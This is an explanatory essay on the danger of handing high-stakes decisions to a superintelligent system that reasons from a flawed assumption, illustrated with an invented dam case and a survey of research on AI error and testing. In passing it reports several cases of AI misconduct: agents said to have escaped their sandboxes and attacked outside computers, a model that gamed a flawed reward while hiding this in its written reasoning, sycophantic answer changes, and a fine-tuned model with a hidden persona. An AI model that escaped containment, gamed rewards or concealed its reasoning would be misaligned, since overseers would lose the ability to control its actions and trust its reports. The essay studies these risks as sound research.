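# The risks of giving high-stakes decisions to a superintelligent system that reasons badly

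## What the argument claims

An AI system can outperform every human expert and still reason from a mistaken assumption. If people let it make decisions that could cause very large or hard-to-reverse harm, the damage depends on how much the system decides and how little anyone checks. Here the system has the right aim but gets something else wrong, whereas the better-known worry about advanced AI is that machines will pursue aims of their own. A superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every intellectual field, does not exist yet, so the evidence comes from formal models, today's weaker AI systems and older automated ones.

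In an invented case, thirty dams along one mountain range supply water and power to the valleys below. The public authority that runs them lets a system set their water levels because it forecasts rainfall, demand and river flow better than any hydrologist. The system shares the authority's goals of plentiful water in the dry months and no flooded towns. But the rainfall records it learned from contain no case of two great storms in the same week, and it treats great storms as independent of each other. It therefore estimates the chance that full reservoirs will overflow in a given year at 1 in 10,000, when the true chance is 1 in 200. So it keeps the reservoirs fuller than the engineers used to, and for eleven years the valleys have cheap power and no shortages. In the twelfth year, two storms hit the whole range four days apart, and the reservoirs have no room for the water.

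Nobody in this story wanted a flood. With the right number, the same system pursuing the same objective would have lowered the water.

The general argument runs as follows.

1. A very capable system can still reason badly about some things.
2. People will give it consequential decisions, because it is usually right.
3. Its errors will be hard for those people to see.
4. The harm from an error grows with the system's reach and autonomy.
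5. Some of that harm nobody can undo.

If all five hold, a superintelligence that shares everyone's aims could still cause enormous and permanent harm.

A high-stakes decision is one whose worst outcomes are very large, hard to reverse, or both. Delegation means letting a system settle a decision, whether or not anyone formally hands over control. An engineer who sets the water to whatever level the screen shows, with no independent check, has delegated the decision. Flawed reasoning is any fault in how a system gets from evidence to a conclusion or a choice, including a wrong starting assumption, such as that storms are independent. Reach is how much a system's decisions affect, measured by the options open to it and the people and institutions that follow it. Autonomy is how much it may do before a person approves, checks or stops it. The dam system has modest reach and nearly complete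 autonomy.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because support for one step does not carry over to the whole chain. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this for catastrophe arguments in general.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that a very capable system could have a subtle, stable weakness that causes bad decisions only in unusual situations. Skeptics can object that if a human can see that a choice is bad, a system at or above the human level should see it too, and the paper concedes that this makes such failures hard to think of. Its simple example is evidential decision theory, roughly the rule of choosing whichever action is the best sign of a good outcome. The rule normally recommends excellent choices, but it can fail when an action and an outcome are correlated without one causing the other.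 Similarly, the dam system handles every ordinary season superbly but can fail when two storms come in one week. A brilliant system with a serious flaw is therefore at least a coherent idea, though this doesn't settle whether a real superintelligence would have such a flaw.

The claim that people will delegate is easier to believe. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki entry on existential risk, predicts that AI systems will become much more competent than people at making decisions, and infers that most decisions will go to them wherever competence matters. People could also delegate because the systems are cheaper or faster. Rivalry can push people to delegate even when they have doubts, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) singles out military applications, where competitive pressure could lead to deployment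 despite the risks. AI Impacts also gives the main counterargument: people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software far superior to them, even when it makes many "decisions" along the way. That is true of a route planner, but the counterargument depends on people being able to recognize bad decisions, as a driver can when a route ends in a lake.

The dam authority could hardly have seen its error from the record. If the true chance of disaster is 1 in 200 a year, the chance of eleven years without one is about 95%. If it is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 99.9%. Eleven good years are almost as likely under either figure, so they give the authority almost no reason to prefer one over the other. The system could also be well calibrated on ordinary rainfall, meaning that its stated confidence closely matches how often its statements prove right, and the authority still couldn't tell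 from this how well calibrated it is on twin storms.

Talking with the system may not help either. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (2026) describes how people mistake fluent output for well-grounded output, and take a model's agreement with their intuition as confirmation even when both are wrong. The paper warns that such errors accumulate unnoticed in clinical, legal, financial and policy work. The wider habit of accepting a machine's output and overlooking evidence against it is called automation bias. The system may also lack context that people have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes this risk for systems with access only to digital records. For example, some families in the valleys might remember a twin storm from before the first rain gauge, but nobody asked them.

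### Bias, noise and misaligned values

Before the flood, the authority could have asked the system a hundred times for the yearly chance of overflow. If the answers had scattered widely around the correct figure of 1 in 200, the fault would have been noise, an error that varies from one answer to the next, and their average would have been about right. In the story, the answers would have clustered at 1 in 10,000. This is bias, an error in the same direction each time, so averaging the answers does not remove it. A system with misaligned values has aims that differ from those of the people it acts for. Such a system might correctly estimate the chance at 1 in 200 but fill the reservoirs anyway, because its training rewarded electricity sales and gave the towns almost no weight.

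Statisticians have an exact version of the split between bias and noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply it to AI systems with the identity

error = bias² + variance,

where variance is the part that comes from inconsistency between attempts. They drew 320 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini model to each question in a set of hard science problems, and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group. Bias did not move. This is about as clean a demonstration as one could want that repetition cures noise and nothing else.

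The same identity does not help with the other distinction, because Hägele and colleagues count any consistent deviation from the target as bias, whether it comes from a wrong goal or a mistake about the facts. A system that believes floods are rare and a system that does not care about floods would both score high on bias. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls a harmful output a "mistake" if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend. This definition correctly separates the two dam systems, but applying it requires finding out what a system knows, which cannot be inferred from the water level because the level is the same in both cases.

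On the strictest reading, watching an agent for longer does not help an observer work out what it wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores outcomes and so encodes what the agent wants. The planner turns any reward function into a way of acting, and so contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and tries to infer both R and p from it. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any aims, given a suitable pattern of irrationality.

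The paper finds, surprisingly, that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way around results of this kind, does not help. Reversing every score in the reward function, and also reversing the planner so that it treats each reward as its opposite, leaves the agent's conduct unchanged and makes the description hardly any longer. For the dams, this gives an agent that wants the towns drowned and is systematically mistaken about how to drown them, which fits eleven dry years as well as the benign explanation does. Absurd explanations that attribute no preferences to the agent are among the simplest. The simplicity results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and Armstrong and Mindermann claim them only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has precisely defined. They were also writing about how a machine might infer what humans want, though the first theorem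 does not depend on the agent being human.

In practice, people do tell mistakes from bad intentions, because they bring assumptions that no observation supplied. Developers of an AI system also know what they trained it for and can examine its internal workings. Hägele and colleagues use knowledge of the training objective to divide bias again, into the gap between a system's behavior and that objective and the gap between the objective and what its designers intended. This division is harder to apply when a flaw in the system's model of the world produces behavior that looks like bad character. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues mathematically that flattery of users and deception can be rational responses to a mistaken model of the world, and reports experiments on six families of language models whose results fit its predictions.

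Identifying the cause of a failure matters because different causes need different fixes. Better storm statistics would have saved the valleys from the first dam system, but the second system already had those statistics, so supplying them would not have helped.

### The simplest model of the harm

The plainest way to put a size on the risk is to multiply:

expected harm = number of decisions × chance of error × harm per error.

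Suppose the dam system makes thirty decisions a year, one per dam, and an overflow costs $2 billion. The true chance of an overflow is 1 in 200 per decision, so the expected harm is 30 × 0.005 × $2 billion, or $300 million a year. The system estimates the chance at 1 in 10,000, which gives an expected harm of only $6 million. If the extra stored water is worth $100 million a year, the system's arithmetic is correct except for that one input, but it calculates a net gain of $94 million when there is really a loss of $200 million.

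Greater reach adds to the risk by increasing both the number of decisions a system makes and the harm each one can do. *Some AI threats people aren't thinking about*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues, informally, that a minor mistake has a greater impact when an agent has more influence over the world. Greater autonomy adds to the risk by raising the chance of error, which should count only errors that nobody catches in time.

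The formula works for small, separate, repairable errors, such as those made by a system that sets bus timetables. For the dams, it leaves out the three things that matter most.

The formula ignores correlated error, the tendency of several decision-makers, or several copies of one, to be wrong on the same cases. Suppose each of thirty dams overflows once in 200 years on average. If the dams overflow independently, two or more will overflow in the same year about once a century. If they share the same weather and the same mistaken assumption sets every water level, all thirty will overflow together once in 200 years. The average is 0.15 overflows a year in both cases, so the formula gives the same result.

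It also assumes that every error does the same amount of harm. Rescue services that can cope with one flooded valley run out of boats and hospital beds when faced with thirty, so each flood does more damage than it would have done alone. Harm then grows faster than the number of errors, and the $300 million figure is too low.

It also assumes that whoever bears the loss can carry on afterwards. Averaging many attempts reduces noise, but Hägele and colleagues call it impractical for systems that act in the world, because the world usually can't be reset between attempts. An irreversible error doesn't have to cause physical damage. Dai's *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* includes disasters that follow from unwise premature commitments and from unwise hesitation in making commitments, so a system can also lose something for good by waiting. Sienicki and Sienicki object to multiplying capability,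 autonomy and access into one universal risk score, since these factors matter differently along different routes to disaster. They also point out that delegation alone makes nothing permanent as long as people keep effective decision rights, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Irreversibility therefore has to be argued for case by case.

### Where the worry comes from

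Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, made much of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that people may not understand a machine's workings until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is too late to matter, like a driver who reacts only once the car has hit the wall. In his example, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that where a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that nobody can intervene, people had better be quite sure of the purpose they put into it. His conclusion concerns purposes, but the argument from speed applies just as well to a wrong estimate. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*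 (2014), described a larger risk, comparing humankind's future position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Most of the later debate has been about goals, but the book also lists a system's epistemology, including its starting assumptions, among the things its designers must get right. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise covers reliable reasoning in a separate chapter from the specification of values.

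### AI systems in late 2026

No system of autumn 2026 is a superintelligence, and Sienicki and Sienicki, writing that October, caution that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated. Current systems are still formidable. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environments in which the company was running them and attacked outside computers. Their reliability is also uneven. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (October 2026) examines cases in which a system gets every relevant fact right and still chooses the wrong action. Fourteen competent models that answer without long deliberation made 53,382 such errors. All fourteen failed in this way on 141 of the test situations, when none would be expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1, tested as a model that does deliberate, chose correctly in 88% of all the situations but in only 40% of those 141.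 The drop is not an artifact of selection, because GPT-6.1 was not one of the fourteen models whose failures identified the 141 situations. No real decisions depended on these tests, but the errors are concentrated in particular situations, which makes them look much more like bias than noise. A buyer who saw only the 88% would not know which situations those are.

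## Whether greater intelligence would remove the flaws

The obvious objection to the first premise is that a superintelligence would find and repair its own mistakes. Accurate beliefs help with almost any aim. A system that runs thirty dams will run them better if its storm statistics are right, so it has good reason to check them for errors, and by definition it can do this better than any hydrologist. If so, systems stop reasoning badly as they become more intelligent, and the machine in the dam story was never very intelligent.

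The objection that greater intelligence would remove the flaws is sound where feedback is quick and clear. Suppose a forecasting system puts the chance of rain at 10% on days when it is really 15%. Over 1,000 such days, it would predict about 100 wet days, but there would be about 150, a gap more than five times the usual random variation. Any competent statistician would catch that, and a superintelligence would catch it sooner. Computer code is similar, because a test passes or fails within seconds. A system that learns from millions of checkable answers is unlikely to keep a bias about the things it is checked on.

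### Events too rare to learn from

Twin storms give almost no feedback. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, the probability it gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and updates it by the rule

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

The yearly chance of overflow is 1 in 200 if great storms cluster and 1 in 10,000 if they don't. Even if storms didn't cluster, it would take about 600 years without a flood to shift the odds toward that hypothesis by a factor of 20. A single flood multiplies the odds of clustering by 50, but the resulting probability depends on the one the system started with. A system that gave clustering a chance of 1 in 100 would raise it to about 1 in 3 after the first flood. A system that gave it one in a million would raise it to 1 in 20,000, and would need at least four floods before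 it favored clustering, the true hypothesis. A system that gave it zero would never learn, because fifty times zero is zero. The dam system assumed that storms were independent, which amounts to giving clustering a chance of zero.

A superintelligence could work out from the physics of the atmosphere that one great storm makes another more likely, without having to count floods. An optimistic version of this argument holds that an extremely intelligent system would make almost no mistakes. A simulation made of millions of identical parts, such as water molecules, needs only a few numbers to describe them all, so it requires little data. The system could use accurate simulations of molecules to build models of cells that need little computing power, use those to model people, and so on up to whole societies.

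This argument is fairly persuasive for the dams, provided the system thinks to question the assumption of independence. It is weaker at the edge of the system's ability. A more capable system will attempt harder things, such as redirecting the storms instead of storing the rain, and nobody has data on things that nobody has tried. It could stop making errors on old tasks while its errors on new ones remain common and do more harm. A system also can't easily predict one smarter than itself, because accurately simulating the smarter system amounts to building it. Great ability often coexists with serious error. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a gap, but nobody took this as evidence that mathematicians lack reasoning ability.

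### When the faulty part judges the repair

A system can also revise its own methods, but it needs some standard to judge whether a revision is an improvement. Suppose an engineer proposes a new storm model that allows for clustering and recommends lower reservoirs. The dam system evaluates the proposal with the statistics it already has. By those figures, the water given up is worth far more than the flood damage avoided, so the correction looks like a mistake costing $94 million a year, and calculating more carefully would only make the system reject it more firmly.

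Decision rules can block their own repair in the same way. Causal decision theory recommends whichever action causes the best results. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. An agent using the causal rule takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is already inside, and it nearly always gets only $1,000. If the agent can rewrite itself and expects to meet such predictors later, it will adopt a policy of taking only the closed box whenever the prediction comes after the rewrite, because the rewrite causes a more favorable prediction. The rewrite can't affect predictions already made, so the old rule gives the agent no reason to change its behavior in those cases, and it will still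 take both boxes. Many philosophers think taking both boxes is correct and needs no repair, but even if they are right, the old rule determines how much the agent revises.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats a system's epistemology and its decision theory as design choices. This matters because designers could leave both out of the specification only if intelligence automatically supplied good versions of them, and it doesn't. A system with a reasonable starting point can improve a great deal, since many different priors lead to much the same conclusions once there is enough evidence. But a system with a bad enough starting point can't correct itself this way, and it isn't obvious from the outside which starting point a given system has.

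### The dispute over logical infallibility

The best-known attempt to prove that a superintelligence must correct itself is Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, was responding to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make people happy forces everyone onto a dopamine drip, despite their protests. He argued that the story works only if the machine follows a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which it cannot consider that its reasoning might have gone wrong once it has reached a conclusion. But a superintelligence, he argued, would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain unavoidable errors, and that limited resources force it to cut searches short, sometimes at a point that changes the answer. It would therefore know it was fallible while acting as though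 it were not. Loosemore thought no intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction, and predicted that the machine would notice it and modify itself to be safe.

The argument reached the forum LessWrong in 2015, in a bad-tempered discussion titled *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* A user called Furcas agreed that the doctrine was crazy but denied that the people Loosemore criticized believed it. In Furcas's view, the machine in the story would listen to the protests, understand them and update its beliefs. It would still carry on, because its programmers had given it the goal of making people happy, not the goal of doing what they meant. Another participant suggested that the real issue was "value infallibility". A system can be willing to doubt any of its factual beliefs and still have no way to conclude that its goal is wrong. If it can change its goals, then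 the process it uses to change them is fixed instead.

Loosemore rejected this as a restatement of the incoherence he had set out to expose. He granted that certain planning mechanisms would produce the crazy behavior. But he argued that a machine built on them would behave that way throughout its development and would never learn enough about the world to outsmart anyone.

Most of this dispute concerned goals, and Furcas's reply is not persuasive when the system shares its operators' aims. Knowing about the floods would serve the dam system's goals. This is the most favorable case for Loosemore, but his argument is still insufficient. A system can know that it makes mistakes without knowing which of its beliefs are mistaken. It has to act on its best estimate, because if it stopped whenever it might be wrong, it would never act. Loosemore's point about development also applies only to flaws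 that development exposes. A flaw that ruined ordinary decisions would have shown up long before anyone handed over the dams, but rare errors would remain, and the argument about superintelligence depends on those.

### Questions without a known answer

Some errors would go undetected even after a disaster. For example, the authority has to decide how much certain hardship the valleys should accept in dry years to avoid a 1 in 200 chance of drowning a town. A flood can be evidence against an estimate of 1 in 10,000, but it won't show that the authority gave the wrong weight to a farmer's livelihood. Developers can reward answers that people approve of, but this trains a system to give answers its raters find convincing, and the raters may share the mistake.

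Wei Dai has argued for years that AI could speed up technology much more than philosophy, and that nobody understands good philosophical reasoning well enough to build it into a machine. Reasoning may be general enough that a system that became brilliant at everything else would also become good at ethics. But people would have judged its brilliance on tasks with checkable answers, and that record is weak evidence about tasks without them. The lack of checkable answers also limited the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, who could split error into bias and variance only where they had a correct answer to compare with. When they asked models open-ended questions about AI safety, they could measure how widely the answers varied but not how biased they were.

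### Limits on prediction

Other limits come from physics. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) gives the weather as the standard example. Large simulations forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a forecast based on the historical averages for that place. The paper's argument applies to any intelligence that obeys physical law, however much computing power it has, because no instrument measures the starting conditions perfectly. Uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow into uncertainty about large-scale motion surprisingly fast.

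Better measurement buys time at a poor rate. If an error grows by a factor of e^(λt) over a time t, a forecast stays useful for

T = (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error).

If a forecast's error doubles every day, making the instruments a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by about ten days, and making them a million times more accurate extends it by about twenty. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

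A superintelligence would be reasoning badly if it thought it could predict the date of the next twin storm, but its inability to do so would not itself be a flaw in its reasoning. It could still make good decisions, such as keeping spare capacity in the reservoirs all winter. People already cope with weather this way, and a superintelligence should be much better at it. Heninger and Johnson add that in relatively simple chaotic systems the long-run statistics are often predictable even when the particular course of events is not. Good decisions are harder when the statistics themselves drift unpredictably. The frequency of twin storms over the past century may then be a poor guide to their frequency over the next, and a confident estimate of 1 in 10,000 can be wrong for reasons that don't appear in any rainfall record.

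### The optimizer's curse

Greater intelligence can even make one kind of error worse. A system that compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate the value of its choice, even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, because overestimated options are more likely to rank first. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

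Suppose every option is truly worth 0, and the system's estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 options will appear to be worth about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Picking the highest estimate favors options with positive errors, so the system tends to overestimate the option it picks, and by more when it searches more options. This does harm when the system gives up something dependable. If the existing policy is reliably worth 1, a system that searches 1,000 options will typically replace it with one that appears to be worth about 3.2 but is actually worth 0.

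A more intelligent system should make smaller errors, which helps, but it will probably also search more widely. If its errors are half as large but it compares 10,000 options instead of 10, the overestimate rises from about 1.5 to about 1.9.

The remedy is to distrust high estimates in proportion to how noisy they are. Suppose true values vary around an average m with standard deviation τ, and estimates have errors with standard deviation σ. A Bayesian system then replaces each estimate with

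m + k × (estimate − m), where k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

In the example above, the options all have the same true value, so τ and k are both 0. Every corrected estimate is 0 and the curse disappears. If true values vary, with τ = σ = 1, then k is one half and the system moves every estimate halfway toward the average. The winner's corrected estimate is then right on average, however many options the system searched.

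But the correction uses the system's beliefs about m and τ, which are part of its prior. If the system thinks τ is 3 when it is really 1, it will set k to 0.9 and hardly correct at all. The table shows the average result for the best-looking option when m is 0.

| Options compared | Uncorrected estimate | Corrected with the right prior | Corrected with the wrong prior | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
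| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

With the wrong prior, the overestimate is 0.9 for 10 options and 1.8 for 1,000. A system using that prior has applied the textbook correction, so by its own reasoning the problem appears solved.

The problem is worse when the errors are not independent. The dam system's mistake about storms makes it overrate every schedule that keeps the water high, especially those with the fullest reservoirs. A search through more schedules will find the ones it overrates most. George Dantzig, a pioneer of mathematical optimization, once had a computer work out his ideal weight-loss diet, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. That error was obvious, but it is much harder to notice a mistake in a reservoir schedule that looks reasonable to everybody and is the one most exposed to twin storms.

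### The Hot Mess study

This leaves open how errors in actual AI systems change as the systems improve. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by Hägele and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to find out. It separates bias from variance to examine whether stronger systems will fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically.

In the summer of 2025, the team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs graded by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and calculated "error-incoherence", the share of total error that came from variance. It is 0 if a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

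Hägele and colleagues consider their most robust result to be that variance made up a larger share of a model's errors the longer it reasoned or the more actions it took. When they split a model's answers to the same question into those with longer and shorter reasoning, the longer group had a much higher share of variance and about the same accuracy, so the pattern was not just a result of harder questions needing more thought. Giving models a bigger reasoning budget improved their accuracy and, in most cases, slightly reduced the share of variance.

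The findings on size are mixed. Across Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), larger models made fewer errors of every kind. As models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small models of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which means they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

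Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal the AI wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If a superintelligence would fail this way, the dam story describes the wrong danger. An authority could then remove much of the error in the system's advice by averaging several answers before acting, and the faults would be visible as disagreement between those answers.

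The inference drew immediate criticism. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, points out that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. It mainly objects to the measure, which would score a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias as almost completely incoherent, although the model hardly ever made a mistake. The same measure would score a rock as extremely coherent. In a reply to the post, someone from the paper's side agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects more broadly that a hypothesis unrelated to the tested models could also explain the results.

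Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a flaw in the measure. In the multiple-choice tests, the score is very nearly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer divided by the number that differ from the correct one. When the usual answer is correct, the two numbers are the same, so all the error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times out of nine on every question therefore scores a full 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the correct answer once scores 0.125.

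A made-up test of ten questions shows how this can create a trend. A weak model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and is right 80% of the time on the rest. It misses six answers per run on average, but only one of those misses differs from its usual answer, so its score is about 0.17. A stronger model is right 95% of the time on all ten questions. It misses half an answer per run on average, and every miss differs from its usual answer, so its score is 1. The stronger model departs from its usual answers half as often as the weak one, but its incoherence score is six times as high.

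When Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions, the original measure was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest. But four ordinary measures of inconsistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree, fell from the smallest model to the largest in both families and in Llama 3. The claim that larger models become more erratic on hard questions now looks like a result of how the original measure is calculated, though this comparison of sizes doesn't overturn the finding about reasoning length. On questions with known answers, greater ability seems to reduce both kinds of error, as the self-correction objection predicts.

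However, models can improve in general without getting better at every type of reasoning. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* tested 38 models on 383 logic problems generated from a theory of how people reason, which also predicts the fallacies they commit. Models that users rated more highly were no more accurate on these problems. Their errors were more systematic, in that a larger share matched the predicted human fallacies, though the correlation was modest (0.36). Because the problems were derived from a theory of human error, they are not a fair sample of everyday work.

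A system can also stay capable in one area while reasoning badly in another. Graham and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 given extra training on harmless-looking answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. It scored 95% on a standard set of school mathematics problems, against 94% for the original model, so a test of its mathematics alone would have revealed nothing wrong. But it was as likely to answer "Hitler" to the question "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?".

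Ordinary commercial models did far better. Graham and colleagues asked 16 of them, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, short, clear questions on subjects such as medical emergencies and drunk driving. Each model answered 175 questions 20 times each. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. But this doesn't measure whether the shared position is correct.

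## How to test a system's reasoning before relying on it

High scores don't show which flaws a particular system has, so anyone about to rely on it has to test its reasoning directly. The dam authority could change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the decision changes. It could compare the system's confidence with its accuracy, or check whether the reasons it gives are the ones that led to its choice. It could also test the system in a simulation of the decision. Nobody can yet do any of this with a superintelligence. The results below come from language models, some of them old, but the calculation of how much testing is enough applies to any system.

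### Changing a detail that should not matter

The tester writes two versions of each case that differ only in something irrelevant, and counts how many decisions change. In the classic example, a disease is expected to kill 600 people, so a program certain to save 200 is the same as one under which 400 are certain to die. Tversky and Kahneman found in 1981 that most people took the certain option when they read about lives saved but preferred a gamble when they read about deaths, which is called a framing effect. *CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 in which language models showed framing effects about as large as people's, and sometimes larger in models trained to follow instructions.

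Some decisions will change even when the wording stays the same, because models often answer the same question differently on different attempts. Suppose a system decides 100 cases. Twelve decisions change when the tester repeats the same wording, and 30 change when the tester describes the outcomes as losses instead of gains. Without the repeat run, the tester would attribute all 30 changes to the new wording, when roughly 12 are noise and the wording accounts for the other 18.

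One version of the test doesn't require the tester to know the right answers. The tester asks whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe and, separately, whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. A system that answers yes to both has made a mistake, whatever the lengths of the rivers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) gave 4,834 such pairs to a range of models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini contradicted itself systematically on 13% of them and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7%. The better reasoning models did so much less often, with DeepSeek's R1 at 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning at 0.04%, or two pairs. Consistency checks like this are especially useful for questions with no known answer, such as how much hardship the valleys should bear to avoid a flood.

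The irrelevant detail can also be the user's opinion. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) put 500 mathematics problems and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and then objected to the answers. The models changed their answers to agree with the objection in 58% of cases. Such changes are usually called sycophancy, but three-quarters of them were from a wrong answer to a right one, and an objection is sometimes good evidence. The worrying cases are the 15% in which a model gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The dam authority could test for this by telling the system, without giving a reason, that the chief engineer wants the reservoirs full.

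*FramingQA* (2026) puts the suggestion in the question itself, which names either the correct answer or a wrong one. The questions cover law, medicine, finance and robotics. Models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact when the question changed.

When a tester adds a detail to a scenario to check for bias, the detail has to be irrelevant to the decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds sentences to crisis scenarios, such as one saying that a threat endangers the nation's survival, and measures how much a model's choices change. But a threat to national survival is a good reason to decide differently, so the change alone isn't evidence of bias.

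A pass shows that the system ignores the details the tester thought of changing. The dam system would get full marks, because it would put the chance of overflow at 1 in 10,000 however anyone phrased the question.

### Comparing stated confidence with results

To test calibration, the tester collects many predictions, groups them by stated confidence, and counts how many in each group come true.

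A system's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still be far too high on some kinds of question. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions at 90% confidence, 900 about ordinary weather and 100 about unusual weather. It gets 855 of the ordinary ones right (95%) and 45 of the unusual ones (45%), for a total of 900. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but it does worse than a coin flip on unusual weather. A system can also be perfectly calibrated and nearly useless if it just gives the historical average every day.

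The obvious remedy is to check each kind of case separately, which requires enough cases of each kind and someone who knows which kinds to separate. People give clues to where they are weak. Someone who is weak at calculus makes several calculus mistakes and often admits to not knowing the answer. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that language models give neither clue, because their errors are scattered across topics and they sound as confident when wrong as when right. The essay offers no measurements, and *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* found errors heavily concentrated in 141 test situations. Both claims could be true if errors cluster by something other than topic, in which case testers who sort cases by topic would miss the cluster.

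### Checking whether the reasons drove the choice

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit what led to the answer, so steps that look sound are not enough reason to approve a system. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models a multiple-choice question, and then the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

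The team also trained a model in six artificial settings where it could earn a reward for a wrong answer by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, its written reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Testers can plant an influence on a model's answer and check whether its explanation reports that influence. Passing this test is useful evidence, but it covers only influences the testers thought of. An assumption that runs through everything a system learned may never appear in its explanations.

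A more direct test is to change the reason behind a decision and see whether the decision changes. The authority could tell the dam system to suppose that one great storm makes another more likely. If the recommended water level then falls sharply, the decision depends on an assumption about storms that somebody ought to check. If the level doesn't change, storm statistics were not driving the decision, even if the system cited them in its explanation. Of all the tests here, this one is the most likely to have exposed the dam system's flaw before the flood. It takes very little effort, but somebody has to think of asking about storms.

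### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

A tester can also have the system make the decision in a simulation, where it has no real consequences. Payne, a strategy professor at King's College London, did this for nuclear war in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

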